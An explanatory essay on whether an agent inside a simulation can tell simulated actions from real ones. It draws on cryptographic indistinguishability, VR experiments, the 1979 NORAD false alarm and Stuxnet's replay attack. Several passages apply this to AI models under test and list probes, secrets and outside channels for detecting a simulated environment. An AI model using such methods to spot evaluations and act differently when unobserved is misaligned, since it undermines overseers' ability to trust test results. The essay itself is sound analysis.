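# Telling Simulated Actions from Real Ones from Inside a Simulation

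## What it would mean to be unable to tell

An operator at a waterworks presses a button labelled for one of the valves. A lamp turns green, a gauge climbs, and some seconds later the tank level on the screen starts to rise. If the button is connected to the valve, water is now moving through a pipe several kilometres away. If it is connected to a training simulator, no water has moved, and a program has calculated how the lamp, gauge and screen would respond and made them do so. If the program is good, the operator sees the same thing either way. The problem of telling simulated actions from real ones is whether the operator has any way to find out which has happened. It descends from René Descartes's dream argument of 1641, about whether a man sitting by his fire can be sure that he is not asleep, and has since come up in engineering, computer security, physics and the testing of AI models.

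An agent here is whatever chooses actions and receives observations, whether a person, an operator, a program or an AI model. A simulated action is one whose effects stay inside the simulation. A real action is one whose effects reach the physical world outside any simulation under discussion. Only effects on the things the action is about count, such as the valve, the pipe and the town's water, because even a simulated action moves the operator's finger and the simulator draws current. A button with nothing behind it, not even a program, is a different case and usually easy to recognize, because pressing it changes nothing on the panel. In a mixed case, such as a simulator that somebody has left wired to a live pump, a press that the operator takes for practice is a real action, and the screen may look no different.

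The operator is a real agent in a simulated world, with a brain and memories outside the program. An agent may also be part of the simulation, as a character would be if a computer calculated its thoughts along with its surroundings. This difference affects what an agent can do from inside, meaning with only its own observations, memory, reasoning and actions. Whoever runs the training simulator controls little beyond the operator's observations, but whoever runs the character controls all four and could in principle delete its memory of a flaw or the thought that followed from it. An AI model under test is more like the operator than the character, because its computation is real and of the same kind as when it works for a customer. Only the files, users and tools around it are fake. But its testers also write much of what serves as its memory.

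How long someone has been in the simulation also matters. An operator who came on shift an hour ago remembers real gauges, can compare the present ones with them, and will probably find out by tomorrow. Somebody who has lived in a simulation since birth learned from it how water, gauges and time behave, so they would take its errors for how the world works. Whether someone has always lived in a simulation is a separate question from whether they are simulated themselves. A real brain could spend its whole life on fake input, and a simulated character could start up this morning with copied memories of a real life. Those memories would be fair evidence of what real gauges look like.

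### What counts as determining

Whether the operator can determine what the button did depends on what "determine" means. On the strictest reading, the operator must be certain, which requires ruling out every way the opposite could be true. Almost nobody achieves that about anything. By Descartes's argument, even a technician who drives out and puts a hand on the valve could be dreaming. We therefore learn little about simulations in particular from the fact that the operator can't be certain.

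On most accounts, a person can know something without having proof of it. In ordinary speech, for example, we say a technician knows that a valve is open without requiring proof. Philosophers disagree about how far short of proof the grounds for knowledge can fall. Some hold that a person whose senses work properly in a real world knows that it is real, even though a thoroughly deceived twin would feel just as sure. On that view, knowledge depends partly on facts that the agent cannot check from inside, so it is an awkward standard for an agent that has to decide what to do next.

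The most modest reading of "able to tell" is doing better than chance, and it is the only reading an experimenter can score. The experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the operator sits at the live panel or the simulator, repeats this a few hundred times, and counts the correct verdicts. Guessing would get about half of them right. Two environments are indistinguishable when no test available to the agent does better than guessing which one it is in. The coin toss is essential because it makes both environments equally likely. If four shifts in five were live, an operator who always answered "live" would be right 80 per cent of the time without distinguishing the two.

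### When two environments give the same histories

The mathematics for this reading comes mostly from cryptography, where designers need to show that an attacker cannot tell a cipher's output from noise. *Indistinguishability of Random Systems* (Maurer, 2002) describes any device that takes inputs and returns outputs by the probability of each possible output, given all the inputs so far and all the earlier outputs. Two devices with the same probabilities are equivalent, even if their mechanisms or program code differ.

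An environment is such a device, with the agent's actions as its inputs and the agent's observations as its outputs. The sequence of actions taken and observations received so far is the history. The probability of a whole history is a product, with two factors for each step:

(chance that the agent picks this action, given the history so far) × (chance that the environment returns this observation, given that history and that action)

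The agent's factors are the same in the plant and in the simulator, because the agent chooses its actions based only on the history. If the environment's factors also agree for every history the agent could produce, then the products agree, and each possible record of the shift is equally probable in both places. Any verdict the operator might base on the record is therefore also equally probable in both. Choosing buttons cleverly doesn't help, because it changes only the agent's factors, which remain equal in the two places.

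In this argument, "observation" has to cover everything that reaches the agent, including delays and the hum of the fans, so a simulator that gets every number right but returns it too fast does not qualify. The agreement has to hold only within the agent's reach, so a simulator for an operator who never leaves the room needs no water or valve.

Most simulators fall short of the standard, and the total variation distance (TV) measures by how much. Any yes-or-no question about the record of a shift, such as whether gauge 4 ever stuck or whether more than ten presses took over a second, has some probability of a "yes" in the plant and some probability of a "yes" in the simulator. The TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all such questions. It is 0 when the two environments produce the same records with the same probabilities, and 1 when no record can come from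 both.

A short calculation turns this distance into a success rate. A fair coin has seated the operator, who will answer "simulator" whenever the record has some feature B. Half the time the operator is at the simulator and is right with the probability that B occurs there; half the time the operator is in the plant and is right with the probability that B does not occur. Added up, that comes to one half plus half the difference between the two probabilities of B. The best feature to look for is the one with the largest difference, so the best possible success rate is

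(1 + TV) / 2

which is the expression that Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give for telling two sources apart from independent samples. Maurer has its counterpart for an examiner who chooses the inputs. There the largest distance that any line of questioning can bring about takes the place of the TV, and the examiner may adapt each question to the last answer and has unlimited computing power. A distance of 0 means 50 per cent correct, and 95 per cent takes a distance of 0.9.

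Now suppose the simulator is so good that, at each step, the TV between its next observation and the plant's is at most 0.001, whatever has gone before. Over independent steps, these distances at most add up, so after n steps the TV is at most 0.001n. Kontorovich (2024) calls this additive bound trivial in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*. The bound reaches 0.9 at n = 900, so no method can get the operator to 95 per cent with fewer than 900 presses.

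The bound still holds if the operator chooses each press based on the last result. Suppose the plant and simulator run side by side, with their chance events matched so that, while the two records agree, the next entries differ with probability at most 0.001. The operator does the same thing in both rooms as long as the records agree, so the chance that the records differ by step n is at most 0.001n. One of Maurer's theorems has this form. If two systems behave alike until some event occurs, nobody's advantage in telling them apart can exceed the highest probability with which anyone could cause that event. He explains it with a genie who sits inside the system and beeps when the event happens. Until the beep, the examiner can only guess at random.

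The figure of 900 is a minimum, and the true number can be much higher, depending on what kind of difference the 0.001 represents. Suppose the simulator's screen flickers on one press in a thousand and the plant's screen never does. The chance of having seen a flicker passes 0.9 at press 2,302. An operator who answers "simulator" after a flicker and "plant" otherwise is then always right in the plant and right nine times in ten at the simulator, an average of 95 per cent. Suppose instead that a lamp comes up red or green at random, red 50 per cent of the time in the plant and 50.1 per cent at the simulator. The distance per press is again 0.001, but 95 per cent success now takes about 2.7 million presses.

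Avital and colleagues' estimate for yes-or-no observations covers both cases. The number of presses grows as one over the difference for the flicker, and as one over the square of the difference for the lamp. Kontorovich proved that any estimate that uses only the distances per step must, in the worst case, leave a gap of about the square root of n between its upper and lower limits. An agent therefore has to know what kind of flaws there are as well as how small they are. How fast it can act also matters. At one press a minute, day and night, 2,302 presses take about a day and a half and 2.7 million take five years. A program that makes a thousand calls a second would finish the 2.7 million in 45 minutes.

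If the difference is exactly zero, no number of presses is enough to tell. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a related problem, in which an inspector has to tell from an AI system's answers whether somebody has tampered with it. If the tampering shifts the answers by an average distance ε, a test on N samples gains an advantage of at most Nε, so when ε is zero, no such test can do better than chance. This limit applies only to tests of the answers. The inspector can still detect the tampering without any samples by comparing a digital fingerprint of the installed components with the one on file. Similarly, an operator at a faultless simulated panel may still be able to tell by looking out of the window at the reservoir. The view would also be right only in a perfect simulation, one that reproduces the simulated world's laws and events without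 error.

### From evidence to belief

A success rate describes a method over many trials. An operator with one odd reading on one particular night wants to know how much to make of it, and for that there is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability given to a hypothesis before counting the evidence at hand, and it can be expressed as odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. If one shift in five is an exercise on the simulator, the prior odds of an exercise are 1 to 4. If a gauge then lags, and such lags are four times as common at the simulator as in the plant, the odds become even. A second such lag, with an unrelated cause, raises them to 4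 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent.

With even prior odds, the rule reduces to answering "simulator" if the record is more probable in the simulator and "plant" if it is more probable in the plant. *Computational Indistinguishability* (2010), a set of lecture slides from a cryptology course, sketches the proof that no other rule makes fewer errors. This rule attains the success rate of (1 + TV) / 2.

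Finding no sign of a simulation is evidence against one, though often weak evidence. If real plants always pass a test and half of all simulators fail it, a pass halves the odds of being in a simulation, for example from 1 to 4 to 1 to 8, or about 11 per cent. If only one simulator in a hundred failed the test, a pass would barely change the odds. An agent therefore needs some idea of how simulators tend to go wrong before a pass can reassure it. The operator may have learned this from years of working with simulators and real plants. An agent is much worse placed if everything it believes about simulators came through the channel it now doubts.

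If real and simulated environments are strictly indistinguishable, every history has a likelihood ratio of 1, so nothing an operator observes changes the probability that the environment is simulated. An operator who starts a shift believing there is a 20 per cent chance that it is an exercise should still believe so at the end. Being unable to tell makes the odds fifty-fifty only if they were even to begin with. Any further argument has to be about the prior, which depends on how often exercises take place and whether anyone had a reason to schedule one tonight.

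### Tests that the agent can afford

Maurer's examiner could compute anything, but real agents have limited computing power, so a simulation need only pass the tests that its inhabitant can run. Cryptographers call two sources computationally indistinguishable when no feasible test tells them apart with more than a negligible advantage. They usually count a test as feasible if its running time grows "polynomially", meaning no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The idea took shape in the early 1980s in the work of Andrew Yao and of Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. In *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), Goldwasser and Micali proved that, if a certain mathematical problem is hard, an adversary with polynomially bounded resources will on average find it hard to extract any information about a message from its encrypted form. The encrypted text still contains the information,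 but the adversary lacks the time to extract it.

An agent that can probe its surroundings can gather more evidence than a reader of intercepted messages. *How to Construct Random Functions*, by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, covers this kind of probing. It shows how to build functions that a computer can evaluate quickly from a short random key, but that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from truly random functions, even when it can get their values at any points it selects. The construction needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe these exist, but nobody has proved it.

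A simulator could use a function of this kind to generate the random jitter on its gauges. With a 128-bit key, the jitter would contain at most 128 bits of true randomness however long the shift lasted, and over a long shift its total variation distance from real noise would come close to 1. By the standard of the previous pages, an observer could reliably tell the two apart by trying every key and checking whether one reproduces the record. But there are about 3.4 × 10^38 keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

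"Polynomial" and "negligible" describe what happens as a problem grows, and don't give specific limits for a particular agent on a particular occasion. In *Lecture notes on Indistinguishability*, Reyzin (2019) gives a version of the definition with a specific running time and a specific advantage, because a designer choosing the length of a key needs both. The builder of a simulator would similarly want to know how long the inhabitant has, what instruments it can use, and how small an edge over guessing is small enough.

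*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that an agent with more computing power than the simulator will eventually tell the difference. It shows that any process that returns a random yes or no to each input, however complex, has a compact imitation, called a supersimulator. For any fixed level of advantage, there is a supersimulator that even polynomially larger tests cannot distinguish from the original at that level on random inputs. The result does not transfer directly to an agent in a simulated world, because the agent picks its own probes instead of receiving random inputs, and a patient observer may be able to accumulate an advantage that starts below the fixed level.

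An even weaker standard would count only the tests that one particular agent thinks of running. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, built a game on this standard, in which a language model questions an unseen partner and has to say whether it is another copy of itself or a different model imitating it. They also define a version that must hold against any questioner, but they say there is no good way to test for it because there are infinitely many possible conversations. In their games among nine models, the questioners relied partly on style and partly on setting problems in science and logic. One of their proofs uses a simpler test, in which an agent asks for a password stored in its own configuration. An impostor fails unless it could question a genuine copy beforehand and learn the password. Similarly, a secret helps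 an agent detect a simulation only if the people who built the simulation never had access to it.

### Kinds of check

An agent that wants to find out where its actions end has five kinds of check to choose from, alone or in combination:

- Looking for flaws: the agent watches for things that the real environment would not produce, such as a pattern that repeats in what should be noise.
- Probing: the agent acts in order to see how the environment responds, as engineers do when they add a faint random signal to a command and look for it in the readings, a technique known as watermarking.
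- Straining the simulator's resources: the agent demands more detail, more speed or more simultaneous events than a simulator could afford to compute.
- Using an outside channel: the agent consults a source of information that whoever runs the simulation cannot forge or control.
- Reasoning from priors and motives: the agent asks how common simulations of this sort are, and who would have gone to the trouble of building one.

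Watching, probing and straining can succeed only if the two environments differ somewhere within the agent's reach and the agent can make enough tries. Reasoning from priors needs no such difference, but it depends on background beliefs that may have come from the simulation. An outside channel can settle the question quickly if it really is outside. The operator at the waterworks can phone someone at the valve to ask whether it has opened, but if the line runs to the instructors' desk next door, an instructor will answer and say that it has.

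## People in headsets who took recordings for live scenes

In 2012, Keisuke Suzuki, Sohei Wakisaka and Naotaka Fujii of the Japanese research institute RIKEN described a technique called substitutional reality in the journal *Scientific Reports*. Participants wore headsets and saw the room around them only through an attached camera. At times the experimenters covertly replaced the live picture with a recording they had made earlier in the same place.

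### The covert switch

Ordinary virtual reality gives many headset wearers a sense of being in the place they see, which researchers call presence. *Using extended reality to study the experience of presence* (Suzuki, Mariola and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a subjective sense of the reality of oneself and the world. Most people who feel it still know that a computer drew the scene. The 2012 experiment also aimed to make people believe the scene was real, so the team used film of a real room instead of computer graphics.

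A wearer would recognize an ordinary film as soon as they turned their head, because the view would not change to match. RIKEN's *Substitutional Reality system* (2014) explains that the team therefore recorded with a panoramic camera, which films in all directions at once. When the wearer looks left, the computer shows the left-hand part of the recording, as a live camera would show that part of the room, and the headphones play the accompanying sound. Turning the head is an action, and the recording contains a suitable observation for each turn.

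According to Nanowerk's *Head-mounted device manipulates reality* (2012), the experimenters filmed participants while giving them instructions, before asking them to put on the headset. Wearers could therefore see themselves in a recorded scene. *Consciousness and the Invention of Morel*, a paper that compares the system with the recording machine in a 1940 novel by Adolfo Bioy Casares, calls this a doppelgänger scene and adds that wearers could go through the same conversation repeatedly. A doppelgänger scene shows wearers that they are watching a recording, however good the picture is, because nobody can be in two places at once.

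Without such a clue, all 21 participants who did not know what the experiment was about took recorded scenes for live ones, according to the abstract in Phys.org's *'Substitutional reality' system plays head games to explore delusions* (2012). Phys.org also quotes a result in which seven of ten participants could not tell that a given scene was a recording. The other three presumably could, so RIKEN goes too far when it says it is impossible for a wearer to tell the difference.

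The result for the 21 people reflects what they believed more than their ability to tell a recording from a live scene. They had no reason to expect a recording, and someone who thinks deception very unlikely will overlook faint clues that a suspicious person would use. The sample is also small. Even if 13 per cent of people would notice the switch, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that nobody in a group of 21 did.

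The team also tested directly how well people could tell recorded scenes from live ones. The depth of the objects made no difference to how well people did, even though a recording from a single point cannot reproduce how a cup on a table shifts against the wall behind it when a person leans sideways. The substitution worked better when the switch came during a head movement, probably because the whole picture was already moving and a small jump did not stand out.

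The headset also helped by making the live room look worse. The wearer saw the room through a camera and a small display, so the live view had much the same grain and narrow field of view as the recording. The recording therefore only had to look like video of a room, which is much easier than looking like a room seen directly.

### When the wearer does something

The recording responds only to head turns. Recorded people don't answer the wearer's questions. A hand held in front of the camera appears in the live picture but not in the recorded one. If the wearer pushes a chair, they feel it move but see it stay still on the display, and if they walk towards a window, it appears no closer. In terms of the earlier product formula, the live and recorded rooms return the same observations for histories that consist only of looking around, and different ones for almost any other history.

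The illusion that a recording is live depends on the wearer staying passive, and an experimenter can arrange that without arousing suspicion. A recorded experimenter could ask the wearer to sit still and listen. They could even ask how the wearer feels, pause for two seconds and nod. The nod would seem like a response, even though it would come whatever the wearer said.

A wearer who suspects that a scene is recorded can make a request that nobody could have prepared for. For example, the wearer can pick a number from one to ten at random and ask the person opposite to hold up that many fingers. A cooperative live person will get it right every time, while a recorded person will match by luck at most one time in ten. Each correct response therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least 10 in favour of a live scene, and three in a row turn even odds into at least 1,000 to 1.

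Better equipment removes some of these clues. The system in *Subjective feeling of re‐experiencing past events using immersive virtual reality* shows wearers their own hands, trunk and legs inside a scene that sixteen cameras filmed beforehand, so they can no longer recognize the recording by noticing that their hands are missing. The people in the scene still cannot reply. Builders have to compute a scene in real time if it is to respond to whatever the wearer does.

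### The graphics Turing test

In *Graphics Turing Test* (2006), Michael McGuigan proposed a standard for computer-generated scenes, modelled on Alan Turing's proposal to judge a computer by whether people can distinguish it from a human. In one version, the subject operates a robotic arm by remote control, watching it on a computer screen, and has to say whether the arm is real or simulated. In the other, the subject climbs into either a real vehicle or a motion simulator with screens for windows, and has to say which it is. The simulation passes if subjects do no better than guessing.

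The arm version replaces the valve in the waterworks problem with an arm. It counts only the tests a human subject thinks of and has time to run. McGuigan allows the subject to wear an eye patch because stereo vision is hard to simulate.

He regarded interaction as the main difficulty, and estimated the computing power it would require from a set of computer images of the Parthenon that he considered essentially indistinguishable from reality. Each image had taken one processor two hours. A film-maker can wait that long, but a subject steering an arm needs a new image about every thirtieth of a second, and the computer cannot prepare it in advance because it depends on what the subject does next. Producing 30 images a second, at 7,200 seconds of processing each, would take 216,000 such processors, even if they could share the work without loss. Hardware has improved enormously since 2006,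 so the figure is out of date, but the reasoning still suggests how a subject might strain the simulator's resources, for instance by moving the arm quickly or dipping it into water in front of a mirror.

In *Practical Implementation of a Graphics Turing Test* (2012), Borg, Johansen and colleagues ran a much reduced version. They built a long box, black inside, with a blue cardboard pyramid at the far end. They could replace that end with a monitor showing a computer model of the pyramid. Subjects looked at each for ten seconds, with one eye, through a hole 2.1 centimetres wide, and then picked the one they thought was real. Eight people gave five answers each, and 22 of the 40 were correct, where guessing would give about 20. In a second experiment, with a styrofoam sphere and again eight people, 25 of 40 were correct.

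Both objects passed, but by a lenient rule. Borg and colleagues required only 95 per cent confidence that people would mistake the virtual object for the real one more than 19 per cent of the time. With 40 answers, 13 mistakes are enough to pass, even if people picked the real object the other 27 times. Under McGuigan's stricter rule, the results are largely inconclusive. Guessing produces 25 or more correct answers out of 40 about one time in thirteen, but a group that could identify the real object three times out of four might also score only 25.

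Borg and colleagues also noticed that individuals tended to be consistently right or consistently wrong, so the answers were not independent. Someone who is consistently wrong can probably see that the two objects differ but is mistaken about which one looks real. So an agent that can tell two environments apart may still not know which is the simulation. The subjects at least saw both objects, whereas an operator on shift sees only one panel and has to compare it with memory.

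The set-up also removed most of the ways people normally examine things. Subjects looked with one eye through a small hole, so they had no stereo vision and could not use the shift in view that comes from moving the head. The short viewing time and the bright room kept their eyes from adapting to the dark. With adapted eyes, they might have noticed that the monitor's black was not quite black. Borg and colleagues chose cardboard and styrofoam objects because a monitor cannot easily reproduce the highlights on a shiny surface. The subjects also did not act on the objects, so the experiment left out the part of McGuigan's test that he thought hardest.

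Movement alone made computer images much harder to pass off as real. *Using a Graphics Turing Test to Evaluate the Effect of Frame Rate* reports a follow-up in which animated objects failed the test at 20 and 30 frames a second, even with simulated motion blur, and recommends at least 60. *Perceptual Evaluation of Photo-realism in Real-time 3D Augmented Reality* placed virtual objects in a view of a real scene and found that people could mistake an object rendered in real time for a real one, but only under the best conditions.

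A scene can also look wrong even when the picture has no faults. *UnReal?* describes an experiment in which researchers gradually altered a virtual scene and asked participants how real it seemed. Ratings fell as the alterations grew. Raising the participants' viewpoint, as if they had grown taller, reduced the ratings more than lowering it by a similar amount. People know from experience outside the headset how high their eyes normally are above the floor.

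### Remembering which events were real

An operator who compares a suspicious gauge with remembered ones assumes that the memories come from the real plant. But people who have spent time in both real and virtual places can confuse memories of the two. Rubo, Messerli and Munsch measured how often this happens in *The human source memory system struggles to distinguish virtual reality and reality* (2021). They assume that a memory does not always include a reliable record of its source. When that record is missing, people infer the source from cues such as how detailed the memory is and how easily it comes to mind.

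The 19 participants looked at 30 toy animals, one at a time, for five seconds each. The animals appeared in three forms: physical models on a table, computer models in a headset, and computer models on a monitor. Each round used two of these forms, with some animals shown in one and the rest in the other. The experimenters had told participants to memorize the form in which they saw each animal. Immediately after each round, participants saw pictures of all the animals and said in which of the two forms they had seen each one, so guessing would be wrong half the time.

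Participants were wrong 16.6 per cent of the time when choosing between the headset and reality, and 10.8 per cent of the time when choosing between the monitor and reality. They confused the headset and the monitor most often, at 25.6 per cent. They mistook headset animals for real ones about as often as the reverse, remembering 17.5 per cent of the headset animals as real and 15.8 per cent of the real ones as virtual. Being allowed to handle the animals or turn them around made no measurable difference. When participants were confident of their answers, they were wrong most often about animals they had seen in the headset.

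Participants were right about five times in six, but the conditions favoured them. They expected the question and answered within minutes. The virtual animals were also easier to recognize because the headset's picture was coarse and participants could not see their own bodies in it. The sample was small because the Covid-19 pandemic cut the testing short. The difference between the headset and the monitor was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.03).

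An error rate of this size matters more to someone who practises often. In the experiment, participants correctly remembered 84.2 per cent of the real animals as real and wrongly remembered 17.5 per cent of the headset animals as real. A real animal was therefore about 4.8 times as likely as a headset animal to be remembered as real. Suppose that an operator's memory for pump failures were no better than this, and that nine out of ten of the failures they had dealt with were exercises. The odds that a failure they remember as real was real would be 1/9 × 4.8, or about 0.53 to 1, a probability of 35 per cent. An operator is unlikely to confuse a flood with an exercise, but routine valve checks are easier to confuse, and someone might leave the real valve unchecked because they remember checking the simulated one. Rubo and colleagues similarly worry that architects who work in virtual building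 sites may lose track of which sites they have visited.

*Was it real or virtual?* (2024) found the same confusion with newer equipment and 29 participants, and examined which clues people used. Participants relied partly on flaws such as poor rendering and partly on assumptions about what virtual reality can and cannot do. Both kinds of clue become less useful as the technology improves, and someone with outdated assumptions may classify a virtual scene as real because it looks too good for a headset. None of these experiments used the interactive scenes that AI models now generate as a user moves through them, so their error rates describe older equipment and don't set a limit on what a simulator can do.

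### Hot showers and skateboard crashes

The experimenters controlled little beyond what their subjects saw and heard. A person in a headset can still feel the strap on their head and the floor under their feet, and can reach for a real wall that the display shows somewhere else. Their body gives them information from outside the simulation. To cut off that information, a simulator has to supply touch, heat and motion too.

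Builders can simulate touch if they know in advance what the wearer will touch. In an earlier study that Rubo and colleagues describe, people with a fear of spiders saw a virtual spider and felt a hairy object in the same place. Afterwards they could go significantly closer to a live tarantula than people who had only seen the virtual spider. This method needs a physical object for everything within reach, and a wearer who tries to pick up something the builders didn't plan for will feel nothing there. Heat has the same problem, since the simplest way to make a wearer feel a hot shower is to put them under a real one.

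A motion simulator can partly fake acceleration. It imitates steady braking by tilting the cab forwards, so that part of the rider's weight pulls towards the windscreen. To imitate braking at 3 metres per second squared, it has to tilt by about 18 degrees, which also makes the rider press about 5 per cent less heavily on the seat. Tilting only changes the direction in which gravity acts on the rider, so it cannot make anyone feel weightless or twice as heavy. To make the rider weightless, the cab would actually have to fall, and a five-metre drop gives only one second of weightlessness.

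In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) questions how easily a simulator could deceive a person with a real body, giving a hot shower and a skateboard crash as examples of experiences that are hard to simulate. David Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, asks whether the brain itself has to get warm and be jolted, or only has to represent warmth and motion. He suspects that an advanced simulator connected to a biological brain could produce these experiences in several ways. If the brain is also simulated, he adds, the problem disappears, because the program only has to simulate a warm or jolted brain.

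Godfrey-Smith (2024), in *Simulation Scenarios*, replied that he does not think the body affects the brain except through the senses, but that a crash involves many of them. The skater feels jolts, scrapes, tangled limbs, a moment upside down and the loss of skin through receptors spread over the whole body. Godfrey-Smith thinks people expect too much of virtual reality because they take vision as their model, and vision depends on two small organs that a display can cover. He allows that a simulator might reproduce the other sensations too, and his wider dispute with Chalmers is about whether anybody would do so for billions of people.

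Neither of them offers an experiment, and no existing device comes close to what Chalmers has in mind. The value of a hot shower as evidence depends on which simulators a person is trying to rule out. A headset alone cannot produce the feeling of hot water running down the back, so the shower rules out every set-up in which the experimenters control only sight and sound. If a simulator could send the right signals along every nerve, a simulated shower would feel the same as a real one, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.

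## Control rooms fed with recorded or simulated signals

A control-room operator is easier to deceive than a person in a headset. Almost everything the operator knows about the plant arrives by wire, so whoever controls the wires can replace the readings without having to imitate a room. The operator also has no physical sensations that would reveal the deception, because the control room is real. In 1979 a test scenario accidentally deceived missile warning officers, and Stuxnet, a piece of malicious software, later deliberately deceived the operators of a uranium plant in a similar way.

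### A simulated missile attack on live displays

On 9 November 1979, displays at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) showed a mass missile attack on North America. The missiles came from a test scenario. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), by a White House aide, forwarded an explanation that Secretary of Defense Harold Brown had written for President Jimmy Carter. Brown wrote that the staff on duty could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the alerting and checking procedures for a real one.

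NORAD was testing new software on the same computers that processed live warnings. It had asked for a separate test computer, but according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, the request failed for lack of funds. The Archive says that software simulating a Soviet attack to test the computers somehow sent its output to the regular display. It rejects newspaper reports that somebody had loaded an exercise tape by mistake.

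Nobody found out exactly how the failure happened. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that his investigators could not reproduce it, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. A note in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, a volume of official records, quotes Carter's deputy national security adviser complaining that Brown's memorandum made it impossible to work out what had happened. The officers on duty recognized the false signal within minutes, without needing to know where it came from.

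Sources differ on how long it took to recognise the false alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports three minutes of test data, and eight minutes from its appearance until NORAD judged that no attack was under way. Brown gave less than six minutes, but he was timing from the first alarm to the verdict of an emergency conference that the Pentagon's command centre had called. Either figure is a large part of the time available, since a missile from the Soviet Union needed about 30 minutes to arrive and one from a submarine could need much less.

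In those minutes, ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. These were real launches in response to an attack that existed only in a computer, similar to the mixed case of a training simulator left connected to a live pump. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated.

### How the officers checked

An operator who doubts a gauge can turn a valve and see whether the gauge moves. The officers at NORAD could not test their display this way, because nothing they did at their consoles would change the course of an attacking missile. They had to compare the display with other sources of information.

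*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the warning system as it stood a year later. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars tracked the missile itself. A single fault or natural event is unlikely to cause false readings in both, since they respond to different physical effects. The satellites and some of the radars sent their data directly to the main command posts, which also received the version NORAD had processed. An officer at the Pentagon could therefore look at two displays of a submarine attack, one from NORAD and one straight from the sensors.

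The test scenario appeared simultaneously on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers and long-range missiles. The agreement between these screens was no evidence of an attack, because they all showed the output of the same computer. Data sent directly from the sensors were much better evidence, because the scenario had entered the system after the sensors' direct lines branched off. By Brown's account, officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command noticed discrepancies in less than a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars detected none and the satellites had detected no launches.

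When a sensor detects no missiles, that is evidence against an attack only if the sensor is working and any missiles have had time to come into view. Brown noted that the satellites, their transmission links and the radars were all operating normally. Radars pick up a missile later than satellites do, but the display showed missiles already in flight, so the radars should have detected some of them.

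Officers also had reason to expect a false alarm. According to Hart and Goldwater, they held 78 conferences in 1979 about detections that might have threatened North America, and none of these was an attack. But suppose an officer who saw the display still thought an attack was as likely as not. If the satellites and the radars would each independently miss an attack of that size one time in a hundred, silence from both would be about 10,000 times as probable without an attack as with one, and the odds of an attack would fall from even to about 1 to 10,000. These miss rates are invented, but they illustrate how strongly silence from two independent sensors can outweigh a convincing display.

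The National Security Archive summarizes an argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan that the outcome might have been more dangerous if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. The satellites would then have reported real launches while the display showed an imaginary attack, which could have spoiled the check. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, records that Soviet forces did launch four submarine missiles during training on 15 March 1980, and that one of them seemed at first to be heading for the United States.

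A false alarm on 3 June 1980 was easier to recognize. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater report that officers decided within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow any pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. A competent simulation would have shown the same plausible pattern on every screen, so only the comparison with the sensors would have exposed it.

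NORAD afterwards changed the line checks so that they no longer looked like attack warnings. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct data before alerting the crews. NORAD also got the separate facility it had been refused, at a cost of $16 million, to keep test data away from the live computers.

Advance notice of a test can help people distinguish test data from real data, much as a sensor would. On 6 March 1980, an operator at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and transmitted test data as real. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), participants had received 72 hours' notice, warning lights were on at NORAD, and a voice line connected everyone involved. They recognized the error immediately. The notice had made a test seem more likely to them,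 which would also have made them slower to believe in a real attack during those hours. Hart and Goldwater had a similar worry about the June alarm, and asked whether the command posts could have coped with a real attack that followed a burst of false data.

### Recorded readings at a uranium plant

Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, targeted uranium enrichment facilities in Iran. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and Sinopoli, 2017) cites it as an example of a replay attack, in which an attacker replaces a plant's true readings with a sequence recorded earlier. The plant's operators saw readings from normal operation while the machines were behaving differently. In CITRIS's talk announcement, *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compared replay to intruders playing an old security video during a break-in.

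Looking for flaws is of little use against such a recording. Wearers in the headset experiments could sometimes recognize a recording because it showed them their own bodies from outside. A plant recording consists of real gauge readings, with the right noise and the right relations between gauges. Only the time is wrong, and a plant in steady operation produces much the same readings from one day to the next.

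Automatic fault detectors can also miss a recording. A typical detector predicts each reading from earlier readings and commands, and raises an alarm if the prediction is too far off. When a recording starts, its first readings do not quite continue from the last live ones, so the predictions are wrong for a while. The software then adjusts its estimate of the plant's state to fit the recording. It also calculates its commands from the recorded readings, so it soon issues the same commands as on the day of the recording, and the readings fit them.

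Weerakkody and colleagues cite the condition for this, which is that the plant, controller and estimator together must be stable in a way that makes the initial discrepancy die away. If the discrepancy shrinks by a fifth with each reading, less than 1 per cent of it remains after 21 readings. A detector that averages over a longer period, or has a high threshold, may never raise an alarm.

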